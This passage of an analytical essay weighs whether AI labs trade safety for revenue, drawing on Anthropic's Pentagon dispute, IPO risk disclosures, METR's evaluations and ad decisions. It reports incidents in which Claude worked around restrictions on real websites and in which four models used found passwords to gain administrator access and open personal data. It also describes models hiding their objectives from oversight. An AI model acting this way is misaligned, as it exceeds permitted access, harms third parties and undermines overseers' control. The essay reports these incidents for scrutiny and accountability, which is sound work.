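It is less clear whether the decision harmed users. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned when the ads began. She argued in the New York Times that people had told ChatGPT things they would not tell an advertiser, and that this gives the company a new way to manipulate them. So far OpenAI has kept ads outside the answers, although the experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that persuasion inside the answers would sell far more. The pressure to move ads into the answers will grow if ad revenue falls short of the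 company's targets.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump then announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government in February, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August and called the government's actions retaliation. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

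The Pentagon had agreed in 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million, about 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The designation was a larger threat than losing the contract because it could drive away other customers. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

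Anthropic's revenue still rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Some customers may have liked the refusal, since CNBC reported that Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States within days. Neither fact shows how much the refusal cost. Demand for coding agents was growing so quickly that Anthropic could have lost several hundred million dollars of sales without a visible dip in revenue.

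*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's plans to sell shares, argues that the company's principles are not hypocrisy, because it paid "a real and continuing price" for this one. That price is the best argument for treating the case as evidence. Anthropic may not have expected such a severe response when it refused, but it kept its position after learning the consequences. It also had commercial reasons to do so. Many of its employees joined because of its safety mission, and Nolan reports that the company warns investors that staff may leave if they come to think it has abandoned those values. Researchers who can train leading models are scarce, so losing them could cost more than losing a defense contract.

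### Cutting off the internet and slowing training

Anthropic reported on October 9, 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

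*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes an earlier, more serious group of incidents, in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

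The suspension makes it harder to test an agent that will work on the open internet, and slower testing can delay a release. But Anthropic hasn't said how large these effects are, and the suspension didn't take anything away from customers. The company also had legal and political reasons to act, so a firm that cared only about profit might well have done the same. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and was in court against the government, and its software had been interfering with government websites.

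Slowing the training of new models is a better test, since it delays the product itself. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, after a series of incidents in 2026. Both did so during intense competition. Only the companies know how much they slowed and for how long.

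### Do business customers pay for caution?

If customers pay more for safer models, making models safer can increase revenue. OpenAI's president said in November that businesses now provide most of the company's revenue, according to Landymore, and Anthropic has relied on businesses for longer. A bank that uses an agent to handle payments has good reason to pay for one that doesn't make things up or exceed its instructions.

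Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* claims that business buyers are focusing more on reliability, security and measurable value. The figures it gives, from a survey of 820 people who choose AI products for their employers, don't show this. The most common measures of success were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Buyers may care about reliability because errors reduce productivity, but that is different from choosing a slower or more expensive model because it is safer.

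Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. A company that buys a coding agent gains almost nothing from filters that stop someone else from using the model to design a pathogen. Those filters sometimes block legitimate biologists, who may then choose a competitor's model.

Enforcing usage policies can mean turning away paying customers. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found had violated them. That share of its $16.3 billion first-half revenue is $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Anthropic earned the money before it discovered the violations, so it had a financial reason not to investigate thoroughly, but it did investigate and published the result.

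### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. Mills counts 69,800 words on them, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. The company says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment, because its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic expects that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Nolan warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. In that case, liability would do little to make the company more careful.

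Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best models. It acknowledges that this could conflict with safety, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards. Because Anthropic has committed to spending on compute, a long pause in new models would also leave it with large bills and aging products.

Mills calls Anthropic's IPO filing unusually candid, while Mowshowitz reads it as an attempt to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz argues that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Chakravorti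 (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that a document written for shareholders covers little of what could happen to everyone else.

The number of words is weak evidence for either side. A company can be sued for leaving a risk out of its prospectus, but rarely for including too many, so lawyers have a strong reason to add more. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic's management believes these risks are real, but they don't show much about what it would give up to avoid them.

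Anthropic's corporate structure gives its founders some freedom to put safety ahead of profit. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less for its shares because of this. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold it to its mission. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so for now the protection depends largely on the founders' judgment.

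### Slowing down alone

Anthropic's original safety policy committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

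Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the timing of the change with the company's valuation. The commitment existed when Anthropic was worth $4 billion and was still in place at $183 billion. Anthropic removed it at $380 billion and began the process of selling shares at $965 billion. The article does not claim that one caused the other, and the dates can't show that it did. Anthropic's models improved and strong competitors multiplied over the same years, and either could explain the change as well as the valuation does. Kaplan's explanation is better evidence because a safety-minded company has no obvious reason to invent competitive pressure as an excuse.

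In September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. Anthropic promised to do one part of this alone, which was to let in outside evaluators. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down unless others do. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

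Firms behave this way in the racing models, where one lab achieves little by slowing down alone. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the same pressure from inside. Benton writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety because falling behind is too damaging, and that many safety researchers fear less careful people would replace them if they stopped. Companies that agreed to slow down together could also face antitrust charges, because such an agreement looks like a cartel.

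*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei defends Anthropic against a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, by listing decisions from the past year that cost the company money. They include supporting a California law on AI safety, using strict biological filters, delaying the release of the Mythos model, the dispute with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei argues that a leading company can raise standards for the whole industry, and that it has far more influence than it would if it were behind.

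Calvin's list included the dropped commitment, very large compute purchases, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft law that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Amodei called the compute and research spending ordinary business, defended the policy change as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A company short of computing power, for example, gives up less by delaying a model that is expensive to run. The harder problem is that Amodei's argument can justify almost any commercial decision. If safety requires being at the front of the field, buying more chips and training faster also count as safety measures. The argument would be easier to test if Anthropic said in advance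 which risks would make it give up its lead.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews of the risk reports Anthropic writes about its own models. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from models automating AI research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that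 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than its public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's income depends on making its models more capable, so commercial success will remove the main reason for thinking the current risk is low. Safeguards would then have to improve quickly enough to justify that judgment instead.

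The October review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not remove anything. METR had much more access for two documents it published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

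The other document is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason involves both business and safety, because helping rivals would cost Anthropic sales and speed up the AI race. Readers can't tell which concern mattered more for each removal. Competition therefore affects what the public can learn about safety, even when a company cooperates with its evaluators.

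### Embedded evaluators and promised auditors

Outside evaluators' access to AI companies has grown quickly. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, as part of a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic went further by giving six METR employees desks and company equipment and letting them use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

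Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. Banks, by contrast, can't dismiss their supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR illustrates the problem, but it also shows why METR can understand what it evaluates, since few people outside the labs have the necessary knowledge.

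The evidence so far partly answers Gyges. METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including the one about the early-warning threshold, and disclosed how much the company had removed. METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a release. Cotra raises a different problem, which better access alone won't solve: researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so evaluators have no fixed standard for checking a company's claims.

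Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord in September. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards to meet. The accord is voluntary, and as in financial auditing, an auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid offending it.

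### Do losses cut safety, or do profits pay for it?

One common claim is that losses push labs to cut safety. Another is that profits pay for it. If both are right, decisions should become more cautious as a lab's finances improve. The dated cases don't follow that pattern:

| Period | Finances | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | OpenAI lost $8.8 billion from operations in 2024 | Reportedly denied its alignment team the computing it asked for |
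| Early 2026 | Anthropic's adjusted margin was −13% in the first quarter | Dropped its commitment to pause; refused the Pentagon's terms |
| Second half of 2026 | Anthropic's adjusted margin was positive and OpenAI's −109% in the third quarter | Both reported slowing some training and admitted outside evaluators |

In the same month, with its finances unchanged, Anthropic weakened a safety commitment and risked revenue for a principle. Later that year, one lab near break-even and another with a very large loss took similar steps after similar incidents. Public incidents and rivals' actions explain the timing of these decisions better than profit margins do.

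Investors have paid for most of the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI so far, since neither company had made an annual operating profit by the end of 2025. Comparing companies also counts against a simple link between profit and safety. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had a panel of experts grade seven AI companies on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI, both losing money, received the two highest grades, C+ and C. Meta, one of the most profitable companies in the world, received a D. The grades measure policies and disclosures more than spending, but they suggest that a company's aims matter more than its ability to pay.

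Neither claim has been tested at a lab whose investors stopped funding it. Investment in OpenAI has risen along with its losses, so the company hasn't had to choose which teams to keep. Amazon also covered billions in Alexa losses until a new chief executive reviewed the costs, and then it cut thousands of jobs. A lab that lost its funding would have to choose which teams to keep, and safety research could be cut early because it brings in no revenue.

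Profits can also pay for more safety work while safety's share of the research budget falls. Suppose a lab's research budget grows from $5 billion to $20 billion while the share for safety falls from 4% to 2%. Safety spending doubles, from $200 million to $400 million, but the ratio of other research spending to safety spending rises from 24 to 49. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the safety work needed grows more slowly than the models' abilities.

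### Why these cases can't show how often it happens

This section covers only cases that became public. Companies announce when they give up revenue, but decisions that favor revenue usually come out only when someone resigns, leaks a document or notices a fault in the product.

The cases here can't show how often labs choose revenue over caution, because three were chosen for each side. Counting all publicly known cases could also mislead, because some decisions are more likely to become public than others. For example, labs might face 200 conflicts between revenue and caution in a year and choose revenue in 150. If the public heard about 4% of those decisions and 20% of the 50 cautious ones, it would know of 6 decisions for revenue and 10 for caution. Caution would appear to win most of the time, although it won only a quarter. The bias could also run the other way, because journalists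 look for scandals, and a launch that safety staff quietly delayed by two weeks makes no news.

An auditor could record every release to which safety staff objected, what they asked for and what the company did. Comparing those records with quarterly revenue, and with safety spending defined the same way each quarter, would show whether staff get what they ask for less often when money is short.
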